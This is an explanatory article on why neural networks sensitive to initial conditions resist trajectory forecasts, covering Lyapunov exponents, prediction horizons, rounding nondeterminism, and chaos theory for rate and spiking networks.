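# Predicting and Explaining Large Neural Networks That Are Sensitive to Initial Conditions

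## Why a complete description of a network is not a forecast

A neural network is a collection of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the output to other units. Engineers train such networks to recognise images and write text, and neuroscientists build them to imitate parts of the brain. In both cases, one can write a complete specification of the network, which lists its units, connections and parameters and gives the rule that turns the activity at one moment into the activity at the next.

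One might expect the holder of a complete specification to know what the network will do. For a large class of networks that is wrong. The network that Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, analyses has a rule that fits on one line:

xᵢ(n+1) = (1 − h) xᵢ(n) + h Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ(n))

Here xᵢ(n) is the activation of unit i at step n, h is the size of the time step, and Jᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. The weights are drawn at random once and never change. The network receives no noise or outside signal. Yet if the weights are large enough, nobody can tell from the weights alone which units will be strongly active ten seconds later. The only general method is to run the network from its current state, which must be known very precisely.

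Part of the puzzle is verbal, because "predictable" covers several different claims:

- Determinism is a property of the rule. The same state always leads to the same next state.
- Replay is something a computer does. A rerun is a replay if every stored value comes out the same, down to the last digit.
- Predicting a trajectory means saying in advance what particular units will be doing at a particular later moment, given a starting state known to some limited accuracy.
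- Predicting statistics means forecasting averages, such as the mean activity of the network or the share of time that a unit spends above some level.

Clark's network is deterministic, a careful programmer can replay it, and its averages are stable enough for theorists to calculate. Only the forecast of its trajectory fails. Caprara and Vulpiani (2016), in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, complain that eminent people have confused determinism with predictability. The philosopher Karl Popper defined determinism as the possibility of prediction, and the mathematician James Lighthill apologised in 1986 for his colleagues' belief in the determinism of Newtonian mechanics, when only their belief in its predictability had collapsed. On their account, determinism concerns how a system behaves, while predictability concerns what people can compute. They call the two "completely unrelated",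 which seems a little strong because a rule with chance in it sets its own limit on forecasts, but determinism certainly does not guarantee predictability.

### Lorenz and the forecast limit

The idea of a forecast limit came into science from meteorology. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) considered any system described by a fixed number of changing variables. The system's state is the values of all its variables at one moment. Lorenz pictured the state as a point in a space with one dimension per variable, and the point's path over time is the trajectory. For a network of a million units, this space has at least a million dimensions.

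His central argument needs almost no mathematics. A trajectory that stays within bounds forever must eventually come very close to a state it has already passed through. If nearby trajectories stayed together, the system would from then on roughly repeat its past. So if a bounded system never settles into repetition, nearby trajectories must move apart. Any error in observing the present may therefore ruin a forecast of the distant future.

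Lorenz came across the effect by accident in a weather model with twelve variables. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints his account. He restarted a run halfway through by typing in numbers from an earlier printout, and two simulated months later the weather was different from the first run. The printout showed three decimal places, but the machine stored six. The American Physical Society gives the numbers as .506127 in memory and .506 on paper. The gap between the runs doubled about every four simulated days until, in the second month, they no longer resembled each other. In simulated cortex, a single extra spike, the brief electrical pulse by which most neurons signal to one another, can also make two runs diverge.

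The word "chaos" does not occur in the 1963 paper, as Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* points out. In its present sense it means bounded, non-repeating deterministic dynamics in which tiny differences between states grow exponentially on average. The average rate of that growth is the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two trajectories start a distance δ apart and are a distance d(t) apart at time t, then

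λ = lim(t→∞) lim(δ→0) (1/t) ln(d(t)/δ)

The order of the two limits matters because bounded trajectories can only move so far apart. For any fixed δ, the distance between them eventually stops growing, so dividing by an ever larger t would give a result that tends to zero. Taking δ to zero first lets the growth continue. Small differences grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. Caprara and Vulpiani stress that λ does not depend on how well anyone can measure the system, so the unpredictability of chaos is not just a result of poor measurement.

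### How long a forecast lasts

The exponent converts directly into a time limit. An initial error δ grows roughly as δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λt) = Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

In an illustrative network, errors grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 20 milliseconds, so 1/λ = 20 ms. Each unit's activity is a number of order one, and the initial error is 10⁻¹⁶, about the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. The natural logarithm of 10¹⁶ is 36.8, so the error reaches order one after about 36.8 × 20 ms, or 0.74 seconds. Ten more decimal digits of precision would extend the forecast by only about 0.46 seconds. A forecast ten seconds ahead would require knowing each unit's starting activity to about 217 decimal places, far beyond the precision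 of any measurement.

Forecasts of a living brain fail far sooner, since nobody measures a neuron to sixteen digits. With an error of one per cent, the same formula gives a forecast that lasts 92 milliseconds. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) repeats a rule of thumb that useful predictions last no more than two or three times 1/λ, which amounts to assuming an initial error of roughly 5 to 14 per cent.

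Lorenz's accident fits the formula fairly well. His typed number was off by 0.000127. An error of that size takes about 13 doublings to reach order one, or 52 days at four days per doubling, which is indeed in the second month. The Stochastic Lifestyle blog post *How chaotic is chaos?* shows how much more computation it takes to extend a forecast, using the three-variable convection model from the 1963 paper. With ordinary 64-bit numbers, the computed trajectory followed the true one to about t = 35 in the model's units. Reaching t = 60 required an accuracy of about 10⁻³² per step, and the computing time for a batch of 100 slightly perturbed runs rose from about 4 seconds to 500. The post's error estimates are admittedly heuristic, but extending the forecast clearly requires greater accuracy and more computing time.

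The formula gives only a first estimate. The exponent λ is a long-run average, and *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* points out that the growth rate fluctuates along the trajectory, so some moments are easier to forecast from than others. In systems whose parts change on very different time scales, such as turbulent fluids, the horizon may have no simple relation to λ. The horizon still usually grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so much better measurements lengthen a forecast only a little.

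### One bit per step

The loss is easiest to see in a system with a single variable. Caprara and Vulpiani use the rule "double x and drop the whole-number part". If x is written as a binary fraction, such as 0.11010000101…, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part removes the digit that has moved past the point. The fiftieth digit hardly affects the value of x at the start, but after 49 steps it is the leading digit. Someone who knows only the first 49 digits of the starting value knows from then on only that x lies between 0 and 1.

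Another one-line rule does the same thing less transparently:

x → 4x(1 − x)

A starting value between 0 and 1 stays between 0 and 1. The slope of the curve at x is 4 − 8x, so a step can stretch a small difference up to fourfold near the ends of the interval and shrinks it near the middle. Over a long run, the geometric mean of these factors is exactly two. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 2 per step, and each step loses one bit, or binary digit, of information about where x is. This one bit per step is the map's entropy rate, which is the information per unit time that an observer needs to keep track of a chaotic trajectory at fixed precision. Clark describes the same quantity as the rate at which the dynamics reveal information about the initial condition. An observer who keeps watching learns the later digits of the starting value, but too late to use them in a forecast.

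Standard double-precision arithmetic stores 53 significant binary digits, and the map loses about one per step, so the computed values should become unreliable after about 50 steps. *The reliable solution and computation time of variable parameters Logistic model* (2016) cites a 2007 study by Oteo in which the computed values did depart from the correct ones beyond step 50. Angelidis and colleagues checked the rule at much higher precision. The error first exceeded 0.01 at step 1,656 with 500 decimal digits and at step 3,320 with 1,000 digits, or about 3.3 steps per decimal digit. The map has an explicit formula for its nth value, but evaluating that formula loses digits just as fast.

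When the doubling rule starts from many points packed into a tiny interval, the points eventually spread evenly between 0 and 1. Caprara and Vulpiani show that they reach the same even spread wherever the interval lay. The time this takes grows only logarithmically as the interval shrinks. So at about the time a forecast of x becomes worthless, a forecast that x will spend a tenth of its time between 0.3 and 0.4 becomes very good. This statistical forecast requires no knowledge of the starting state.

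A computer does not always reproduce those averages. When it applies the doubling rule in ordinary binary arithmetic to a number between one half and one, it runs out of digits after at most 53 steps, and x stays at zero from then on. The run is perfectly repeatable, but its statistics are meaningless. *Global Orbit Patterns for Dynamical Systems On Finite Sets* (2009) tried x → 4x(1 − x) in double precision from 1,000 random starting points and found periodic cycles, so for a substantial fraction of starts the long-run behaviour contradicted that of the true map. Lorenz had foreseen that a machine with a fixed number of bits must eventually repeat itself, because it has finitely many states. He also explained that this matters less for a system with many variables, which has far more states than any run has steps. Motter and Campbell add that, over a given stretch, a computed chaotic trajectory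 stays close to the exact trajectory from some slightly different starting state, a property known as shadowing. Lorenz's rounded run was therefore as representative of his model as the original.

### Rounding belongs to the specification

An exact replay of a network requires grouping additions the same way each time, a detail that the network's equations do not specify. Under the IEEE 754 standard, computers round the result of each operation to the nearest number they can store. CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors, and PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, both round this way, according to *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026). Because of this rounding, a sum can depend on how its terms are grouped. In Python, which uses double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

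The input to a unit is often a sum of thousands of terms, and a parallel processor may add them in a different order each time. Two supposedly identical computations can then differ in the last digit, which is called numerical nondeterminism. If the network is chaotic, this difference soon grows large enough to change the first digit. The initial discrepancy is about 10⁻¹⁶, the same size as the error that swamped the example network in 0.74 seconds.

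The same thing happens when a programmer rearranges a formula. Mathematically, 4x(1 − x) equals 4x − 4x², but the two round differently, and after some fifty steps the two programs' outputs are typically unrelated. *Double Precision Computation of the Logistic Map Depends on Computational Modes* (2013) reports that the processor's settings can matter too. Results are just as sensitive to parameters as to states. In an example from Stochastic Lifestyle, one constant of Lorenz's convection model was changed from 10 to 10.000000000000001, and the two solutions split at around t = 45. A specification meant for replay therefore has to include the number format, the order of operations and every digit of every weight, though these details usually aren't needed to forecast averages.

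### Three trajectories of an artificial network

Brains and simulated circuits have one obvious trajectory, the activity of their units, but artificial networks have more than one. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) separates three "clocks" in a language model, a network that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word).

While a network is in use, its state is the activity of its units, and its weights stay fixed. Activity can continue indefinitely in a recurrent network, whose connections form loops. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, activity passes once through a stack of layers and stops.

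During training, the weights are the variables that change, and the trajectory is the path they take together. Each step adjusts all of them slightly to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. The batches usually come in random order, but the program generates its random choices from a seed, a number that makes them repeatable, so the training run can still be deterministic.

In text generation, the state is the whole text so far. The model uses that text to compute a probability for every possible next token, one token is chosen and added to the text, and the longer text becomes the next input. The choice may be random, in which case a fixed seed again makes it repeatable.

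These trajectories are nested, since training sets the weights and every new token requires a full pass through the layers. Sensitivity in one does not establish sensitivity in another. For example, a tiny disturbance during training might lead to completely different weights, while both the original and the disturbed run still produce networks in which small errors in activity have little effect.

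A single pass through the layers can amplify errors enormously, but it is not chaotic in the strict sense, because a Lyapunov exponent is a limit over infinitely many steps. Farid counts between 6 and about 100 layers, each with its own weights. Similarly, applying x → 4x(1 − x) twelve times gives an ordinary polynomial that magnifies a typical small error about 4,000 times. This loses about 12 of the 53 bits of precision, and the other 41 survive because the iteration stops there. One can measure the average error growth per layer in a fixed stack, a finite-time exponent, but its value depends on the input and on where the stack ends.

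Some authors use "chaotic" more loosely. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, followed rounding errors through the layers of transformers and found that in the early layers a small disturbance either grew rapidly or vanished. They call the regime in which rounding errors dominate the output "chaotic". It occurs when input changes are large enough to have an effect but too small to outweigh the rounding. This sensitivity matters for replay, but it gives no prediction horizon in the sense of the formula above. Such a horizon requires steps that can continue without a fixed end, as they can when a recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself.

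## Theory of chaos in networks of continuously active units

The standard model of chaos in a recurrent network dates from 1988, when Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers published *Chaos in Random Neural Networks*. The model has N units, and the activation xᵢ of unit i changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ)

The function φ is usually tanh, which is almost linear for small inputs and flattens out at −1 and +1 for large ones. The leak term −xᵢ makes the activation of a unit without input shrink by a factor of e per unit of time. Neuroscientists interpret φ(xⱼ) as a firing rate, so they call such models rate networks. Clark's one-line rule is the same model in discrete time and becomes this equation as the time step h shrinks to zero.

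Each coupling Jᵢⱼ is an independent random number with mean zero and variance g²/N. Each unit sums N inputs, so dividing the variance by N keeps the total input about the same size in small and large networks. The only remaining parameter is the coupling strength g.

### Where silence becomes unstable

If all activations are zero, they stay at zero. To test whether this silent state is stable to small disturbances, one can replace φ(x) with x, because tanh has slope one at the origin. An eigenvector of J is a pattern of activity that J multiplies by a number μ, its eigenvalue. The leak subtracts one from μ, so the pattern changes as e^((μ−1)t). The eigenvalues are generally complex. The imaginary part of μ makes the pattern oscillate, and only the real part determines whether it grows or shrinks.

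The eigenvalues of a large random matrix of this kind spread evenly over a disc of radius g centred on zero (the circular law). The largest real part is therefore g, and the fastest growth rate is g − 1. Every pattern dies away when g is below 1, but some grow when g is above 1 because part of the disc then has a real part above 1. At g = 1.5, that part is about 11 per cent of the disc's area, so about 1,100 patterns grow in a network of 10,000 units. The threshold is exact only in the limit of infinitely many units.

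This calculation shows only that the network stops being silent. Growing activity soon reaches the flat parts of tanh, which stop the growth, and the simplified equation no longer applies. *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (Crisanti and Sompolinsky, 2018) explains that if the couplings were symmetric, so that unit i affected unit j exactly as j affects i, the activity would lower an energy function until it came to rest. Independent random couplings are not symmetric and have no such energy function, so the network could come to rest, repeat itself forever or become chaotic.

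### Two copies of one network

Theorists answer the question with mean-field theory, which replaces the whole network with one typical unit. The input to a unit is a sum of many terms with independent random couplings, so in a large network it behaves like a random signal with a Gaussian distribution. Such a signal is completely described by the correlation between its values at two moments a time s apart. The input comes from other typical units, so its correlation must equal g² times the correlation of a typical unit's output. Solving the theory means finding a correlation that satisfies this condition.

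The only solution for g below 1 is silence, but there are many solutions for g above 1. In some the activity is constant, in others it oscillates, and in one the correlation between a unit's current and earlier activity fades to zero as s increases. Crisanti and Sompolinsky show that the constant and oscillating solutions are unstable, so a large network ends up in the solution where the correlation fades.

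Fading memory looks like chaos, but random noise would produce it too. To test for chaos directly, the theory follows two copies of the network with identical couplings and almost identical starting states. The inputs to the two copies are almost perfectly correlated, and the small shortfall from perfect correlation measures the squared distance between them. Mean-field theory gives an equation for the growth of this shortfall. It has the same form as the Schrödinger equation for a particle on a line, with the time lag s in place of the particle's position. If E₀ is the lowest energy that this equation allows, the largest Lyapunov exponent is

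λ₁ = −1 + √(1 − E₀)

The exponent is positive if E₀ is negative, and one can show that E₀ is negative without solving the equation. If one copy runs a little behind the other, the gap between them neither grows nor shrinks on average, which corresponds to a solution with zero energy. That solution changes sign once as a function of s. The lowest-energy solution of such an equation never changes sign, so its energy, E₀, must be below zero. The network is therefore chaotic for every g above 1.

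How chaotic the network is depends on g. Just above the threshold, the divergence rate λ₁ is about (g − 1)²/2, and at strong coupling it grows in proportion to ln g. Crisanti and Sompolinsky remark that the rate vanishes at strong coupling, but their own formula contradicts this. At g = 1.1, a small error takes about 200 time units to grow by a factor of e, while a unit's memory of its own activity fades in about 17. Someone who knows the starting state to one per cent could then forecast for roughly 900 time units, more than fifty times as long as that memory lasts. Weakly chaotic networks are therefore quite forecastable, even though their activity looks random.

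### One growth rate for every direction

The largest exponent describes how fast two nearby states typically separate, but a network of N units has N exponents. As the network runs, a tiny ball of starting states stretches in some directions and shrinks in others until it becomes a long, thin ellipsoid with N axes. The exponents are the average growth rates of these axes. Listed in descending order, λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_N, they form the Lyapunov spectrum.

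Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, computed the full spectrum of Lyapunov exponents numerically. They started with a set of perpendicular arrows at the network's current state, each representing a tiny disturbance, and calculated how the network would stretch and turn them at every step. All the arrows would soon point in the fastest-growing direction if left alone, so the program regularly made them perpendicular again and recorded how much each had stretched. The exponents are the long-run averages of the logarithms of these stretching factors.

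The spectrum gives two useful quantities. The first is the entropy rate, which is at most the sum of the positive exponents and equals that sum under conditions that researchers usually assume for these networks. Dividing the sum by ln 2 converts it to bits. The doubling rule's only exponent is ln 2, so its entropy rate is one bit per step.

The attractor dimension measures how much room the activity takes up. An attractor is the set of states that a network keeps visiting once it has settled down. The sum of the first k exponents is the growth rate of a small k-dimensional volume, so the dimension is the value of k at which this sum falls to zero:

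D = k + (λ₁ + … + λ_k)/|λ_(k+1)|

Here k is the largest number for which the sum is at least zero. If the exponents are 0.2, 0 and −0.5, then k is 2 and D is 2 + 0.2/0.5 = 2.4. Mathematicians have proved only in special cases that this formula gives the true dimension of an attractor, as Clark notes.

A network can become more predictable even as the dimension of its attractor rises. Engelken and colleagues also studied networks of LSTM units, which have gates that let them hold information for a long time. When they adjusted the gates to hold it longer, the largest exponent and the entropy rate fell while the attractor dimension rose. Many exponents had moved close to zero, where they add almost nothing to the entropy rate but still count towards the dimension.

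### Chaos that grows with the network

Engelken and colleagues plotted the Lyapunov exponents of the 1988 model against their rank divided by N, the number of units, and networks of different sizes gave the same curve. Doubling N therefore doubles the number of unstable directions, the entropy rate and the attractor dimension. This proportional growth is called extensive chaos, and it held in simulations over two orders of magnitude in N.

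Extensive chaos is more surprising in this network than in a fluid. A larger volume of fluid contains more patches that hardly affect one another, but every unit in this network connects to every other, and some systems with global coupling do not show extensive chaos. The 1988 paper anticipated that the number of positive exponents would grow in proportion to N, but left the "evaluation of the whole distribution of Lyapunov exponents" as an open problem.

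Clark solved this problem in October 2026, at the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics. His method finds the share of exponents below any chosen value s. He first subtracts s from every exponent by shrinking all disturbances slightly at each step, so that the directions with exponents below s now decay. He then gives the system a kick and finds the one response that dies away in both the future and the past, by running the decaying part of the kick forwards in time and the growing part backwards. Immediately after the kick, the response contains only the decaying part, and averaging it over all possible kicks gives the share of directions that decay. This step is exact for a network of any size. For the limit of large N, he adds one unit to a large network, works out how the unit and the network affect each other, and requires the new unit to behave like the others.

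The derivation assumes without proof that two limits can be taken in either order, but the evidence for this is good. The theory reproduces the known largest exponent and spectrum of the silent state, and its predictions closely match simulations with 4,096 units. Clark had thought the problem analytically intractable until OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra produced a first derivation in 100 minutes. He then worked out the clearer version with that model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which also wrote the simulation code.

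Engelken and colleagues found that in continuous time the attractor's dimension never exceeds about a tenth of N, however strong the couplings. Correlations between pairs of units vanish in a large network, so looking only at pairs might suggest that the units are independent and their activity fills all N dimensions. Relations among many units at once keep the dimension much lower. Principal component analysis, a common way to estimate the dimension of brain recordings, relies on pairwise correlations and can miss such relations. It also gave different estimates for x and φ(x), although both describe the same activity.

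The figure of one tenth depends on the time step. When the step h is large, the largest exponent changes only moderately, but the entropy rate and the dimension rise sharply. A simulation with large steps is therefore a different dynamical system, with more unstable directions than the continuous network it is meant to approximate.

### A forecaster of 10,000 units

Suppose a forecaster has the complete specification of a chaotic network of 10,000 units, in which small errors grow by a factor of e every 20 milliseconds. The attractor dimension is at most about 1,000, so in principle around 1,000 numbers are enough to specify where on the attractor the network is, but nobody knows a convenient set. The attractor is crumpled and winds through all 10,000 dimensions, so recording only 1,000 of the units would not determine the network's state.

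To estimate roughly how much information a forecast needs, suppose that the exponents fall in a straight line from λ₁ = 50 per second, with a dimension of exactly 1,000. Then 500 exponents are positive, with an average of 25 per second. They add up to 12,500 per second, or about 18,000 bits per second after dividing by ln 2. An observer tracking the network at fixed precision would need at least that much new information every second, and twice as much for a network twice as large. The real spectrum is curved, so this is only an illustration.

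Forecasting one second further ahead requires the same 18,000 bits in advance, as extra digits of the starting state. The fastest-growing direction alone requires 72 of these bits, or about 22 decimal digits. Engelken and colleagues found that this direction involves an effective number of N/3 units, here about 3,300, and that the units that matter most change over time. Measuring only a few units very precisely would therefore not be enough. In practice, the forecaster would need about 22 more digits for each of the 10,000 units, or about 720,000 bits in total.

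The forecast fails quickly even if only one unit's activation is unknown. If the forecaster knows 9,999 activations perfectly and nothing about the last one, the root-mean-square error over the network is about 1/√10,000, or one per cent. As before, an error of that size limits the forecast to about 92 milliseconds. In a network of a million units, one unknown activation limits the forecast to about 138 milliseconds.

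### Better statistics, the same horizon

As the network grows, λ₁ quickly settles to a fixed value, so the forecast horizon for a given error per unit hardly changes. But the network's statistics become more predictable. Mean-field theory ignores the particular random couplings, which causes an error in network averages of order 1/√N, or roughly one per cent for 10,000 units and a tenth of a per cent for a million. From g alone, the theory predicts how strongly a typical unit fluctuates, how long its memory lasts and how fast errors grow. These predictions would be exact in an infinite network, although its trajectory would be no easier to forecast.

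Someone who knows the individual couplings can predict more detailed statistics. Clark describes recent work on the covariances of the activity, which measure how strongly each pair of units tends to rise and fall together. In a large network, these covariances match those of a much simpler network with the same couplings but with linear units that receive random noise as input. One can calculate them directly from J without running a simulation.

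The simpler network is stable. Two copies of it that receive the same noise converge whatever their starting states, whereas two copies of the chaotic network separate. Two networks can therefore have identical covariances when only one is sensitive to its starting state, so even exact measurements of covariances cannot show whether a network is chaotic.

### Errors in the weights

A network of 10,000 fully connected units has 100 million weights, and the forecaster may not know these exactly either. An error in a weight acts like a new error in the state at every moment, and the earliest of these has the longest time to grow. If each weight is off by 0.1 per cent, each unit's input is off by about the same proportion. Even if the forecaster knew the starting state perfectly, the forecast in the example above would last only about 140 milliseconds.

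A small error in the weights could also change the type of behaviour, as a small change in a parameter can in simple systems. The map x → rx(1 − x) is chaotic at r = 4 but settles into a cycle of three values at r = 3.83, and the chaotic range contains infinitely many such periodic windows. *Persistent Chaos in High Dimensions* (Albers, Sprott and Crutchfield, 2006) surveyed a large sample of random neural networks that received their own recent outputs as input. As the number of dimensions increased, the networks had more positive exponents and fewer periodic windows. Small changes in the parameters altered the fine structure of the attractor, but the chaos persisted.

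This evidence is numerical, and the general claim the three researchers draw from it is a conjecture. The conjecture fits the mean-field picture, in which the behaviour of a large random network depends on g rather than on any single weight. A slightly wrong specification should therefore be enough to predict that a large random network is chaotic and to approximate its statistics, though it will give the wrong trajectory.

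### Input that damps chaos

So far the network has had no outside input. Engelken and colleagues gave each unit its own randomly fluctuating input and repeated the same input for different starting states. Stronger input reduced the largest Lyapunov exponent, the entropy rate and the attractor dimension. With strong enough input, the entropy rate fell to zero and almost all starting states led to the same trajectory.

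There are two reasons for this. Strong input pushes many units onto the flat parts of tanh, where a difference in activation hardly changes the output. It also scrambles the activity from moment to moment, so the network is less likely to stretch the same directions twice in a row.

When input suppresses chaos, a forecaster who knows the input exactly no longer needs to know the starting state, because its influence dies away. Without knowing the input, the forecaster still cannot predict the trajectory, since the input largely determines it. Engelken, Ingrosso and colleagues reported in 2022 that in networks where excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, a signal shared by many units suppresses chaos much less effectively than independent signals to each unit, because the network's own feedback cancels most of the shared signal.

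### Order and chaos across layers

The same theory applies to deep networks before training, with layers taking the place of time. Programmers usually start with random weights, and each layer has its own. If the weights have variance g²/N, a small difference between two inputs grows or shrinks in each layer by an average factor of

g √⟨φ′(x)²⟩

Here φ′ is the slope of φ, and the angle brackets mean an average over the units. The logarithm of this factor is also the largest exponent that Clark gives for the recurrent network with h = 1, which has no leak. Reusing the same weights does not change this exponent, because successive stretches are almost unrelated in a large network without a leak.

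In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) used mean-field theory to describe the two regimes. If the factor is below one, the network is in an ordered phase, and different inputs become more alike with each layer. If it is above one, the network is in a chaotic phase, and very similar inputs end up far apart. The total curvature of a smooth curve of inputs then grows exponentially with depth, which lets a deep network represent functions that a shallow one could match only with a huge number of units. The chaos is "transient" because the growth stops at the last layer.

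The transition also affects training. The training procedure passes an error signal backwards through the layers to work out how to change the early weights, and this signal grows or shrinks at the same average rate. With a factor of 0.9 per layer, only about half a per cent of the signal is left after 50 layers. In *Deep Information Propagation* (2017), Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues calculated how many layers a network can have before its output no longer reflects how similar two inputs were. This depth becomes infinite at the transition. In their experiments, they could train networks only up to a few times this depth, so very deep networks had to start close to the transition. Recurrent networks face the same problem when they must learn from events many steps in the past.

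### What random weights leave open

All these results assume that the couplings are random and independent. Training adjusts the couplings together to perform a task, so they are no longer independent, and the initial value of g does not determine how the trained network behaves. Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic network with g = 1.5 to produce a sine wave, after which its activity followed a closed loop. The largest exponent was zero, as it must be for any repeating motion without input. The entropy rate was also zero, and the attractor had dimension one. The individual units still followed complicated paths, none of which looked like the sine wave they produced together.

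The training method also affects how stable a network is. In another experiment, the same team used three methods to train networks of 500 units to respond to a brief pulse with an oscillation of changing frequency. The largest Lyapunov exponent was most negative in networks trained with full-FORCE, a method that can adjust all the couplings, so these networks recovered fastest from tiny disturbances. A theory based only on the size of the network and the spread of its initial weights could not have predicted this difference.

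Training does not always remove chaos. Clark cites work from 2026 suggesting that models that reason by repeatedly updating an internal state become temporarily chaotic on harder problems. To find out whether a particular trained network is chaotic, one has to measure its Lyapunov exponents. The numerical method works for any couplings, and researchers have begun to apply similar measurements to trained language models.

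A negative exponent means only that infinitesimal disturbances die away. Engelken and colleagues point out that trained rate networks often have several stable patterns of activity, so a large enough disturbance can move a network permanently from one to another. In some networks that communicate by spikes, removing a single spike is enough to change the later activity, even though infinitesimal disturbances die away.

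## Theory of sensitivity in networks that communicate by spikes

In a rate network, a slightly higher activation in one unit slightly changes the input to every unit it connects to. Most neurons in the brain send spikes instead, and a spike either happens or it doesn't. A neuron's inputs push its voltage up or down, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. If something raises the voltage by a tiny amount, often the next spike just comes a little early. If the voltage is well below the threshold, the extra voltage may leak away before it has any effect. But if the voltage was about to peak just short of the threshold, the neuron fires an additional spike. Every neuron it connects to then receives a full-sized input, an effect that Lyapunov exponents can fail to capture at all.

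### Irregular firing without noise

Neurons in the cortex fire at seemingly random times, but an isolated neuron responds reliably to repeats of the same fluctuating current, so the irregularity probably comes from the input. In *Chaos in Neuronal Networks with Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Activity* (1996), Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky showed how a network could generate such input by itself. Their network contains excitatory neurons, which push others towards the firing threshold, and inhibitory neurons, which push them away from it.

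Each neuron receives connections from about K others, chosen at random, and the strength of each connection is proportional to 1/√K. The average excitation and the average inhibition are therefore each proportional to K × 1/√K, or √K. If K rises from 100 to 10,000, both become ten times larger, and either one alone would overwhelm the neuron. The two nearly cancel because any surplus of excitation also makes the inhibitory neurons fire more, which reduces the activity. Random fluctuations in the total input don't grow with K, since they are proportional to √K × 1/√K. In this balanced state, the neuron fires whenever a fluctuation carries it over the threshold, and no separate source of noise is needed.

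In the 1996 model, each neuron was simply on or off. *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2010) recounts that nearby trajectories of that model separated faster than exponentially, so its largest Lyapunov exponent was infinite. A rough calculation shows why. If a fraction D of the neurons differ between two copies of the network, about KD of each neuron's K inputs differ. Each of these changes the neuron's total input by about 1/√K in a random direction, so the total changes by about √(KD)/√K = √D. The chance that the neuron is on opposite sides of its threshold in the two copies is therefore proportional to √D. Ignoring constant factors, a difference in one neuron in 10,000 becomes a difference in one in 100 after one round of updates, and in one in 10 after the next.

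### Stable to small disturbances, unstable to one spike

Other balanced networks seemed to behave in the opposite way. Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, simulated leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, whose voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −V + I(t)

where I is the input and τ, here 10 milliseconds, sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When V reaches 1, the neuron fires and V returns to 0. A constant current excited all the neurons, and each spike lowered the voltage of about K others by J₀/√K, where J₀ sets the strength of inhibition. The firing was as irregular as in other balanced networks. Yet every Lyapunov exponent was negative at all the firing rates, coupling strengths and connection probabilities they tried, apart from the zero exponent for a shift along the trajectory itself. With many connections, the exponents approached −1/τ, so a tiny disturbance shrank by a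 factor of e about every 10 milliseconds.

Then they suppressed a single spike. Each of the neuron's K targets missed one inhibitory input, and the network soon fired about one extra spike, which made up for the missing one. The firing rate returned to normal within roughly 1/(Kν) seconds, where ν is the average firing rate per neuron. With 1,000 connections per neuron and a rate of 10 spikes per second, that is a tenth of a millisecond.

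The distance between the detailed states of the original and altered runs grew exponentially at a rate of about 0.9Kν, or by a factor of e every 0.11 milliseconds, and the two runs were unrelated within milliseconds. Monteforte and Wolf call this rate a pseudo-Lyapunov exponent, because the true Lyapunov exponents all indicate that the network is stable. Irregular activity that recovers from infinitesimal disturbances but diverges after a finite one is known as stable chaos, although it isn't chaos in the strict sense.

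### Flux tubes

To find out where recovery turns into divergence, Monteforte and Wolf disturbed the network by different amounts in random directions. Each disturbed run either returned to the original trajectory or separated from it exponentially. The probability of separation after a disturbance of size ε was

P(ε) = 1 − e^(−ε/ε₀)

They concluded that the state space consists of a tangle of "flux tubes", each surrounding one stable trajectory. Two states in the same tube converge, while neighbouring tubes separate exponentially. The negative exponents describe the convergence within a tube, and the pseudo-Lyapunov exponent describes how fast neighbouring tubes separate, so the two results are consistent. ε₀ is the typical radius of a tube.

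Puelma Touzel and Wolf (2017), in *Statistical mechanics of phase space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits*, worked out what happens at the border of a tube. Suppose neuron B inhibits neuron A, and A normally fires just before B. A small disturbance shifts both spikes slightly, but the shift fades as long as the spikes keep their order. A larger disturbance makes B fire first, so its inhibition reaches A just before A would have fired and delays A's spike by about 1/(Kν), a tenth of a millisecond in the example.

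That delay is long enough to do damage. Spikes from neurons connected to A also occur about once every 1/(Kν) seconds, so A's late spike will typically change places with another one, which causes further delays. A also carries its delay into all its later spikes and so keeps causing new swaps. The number of swaps m therefore grows in proportion to itself:

dm/dt = Kν m

This gives exponential growth at the rate Kν, close to the 0.9Kν in the simulations.

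### How wide the tubes are

The same theory gives the typical radius of a tube:

ε₀ ≈ J₀/(√(KN) ν τ)

Here N is the number of neurons. Distances are measured in a space where each neuron's position runs from 0 just after a spike to 1 at the threshold. Quadrupling the number of neurons or the connections per neuron halves the radius, as does doubling the firing rate. In each case there are more spikes that could change places. Stronger inhibition widens the tubes.

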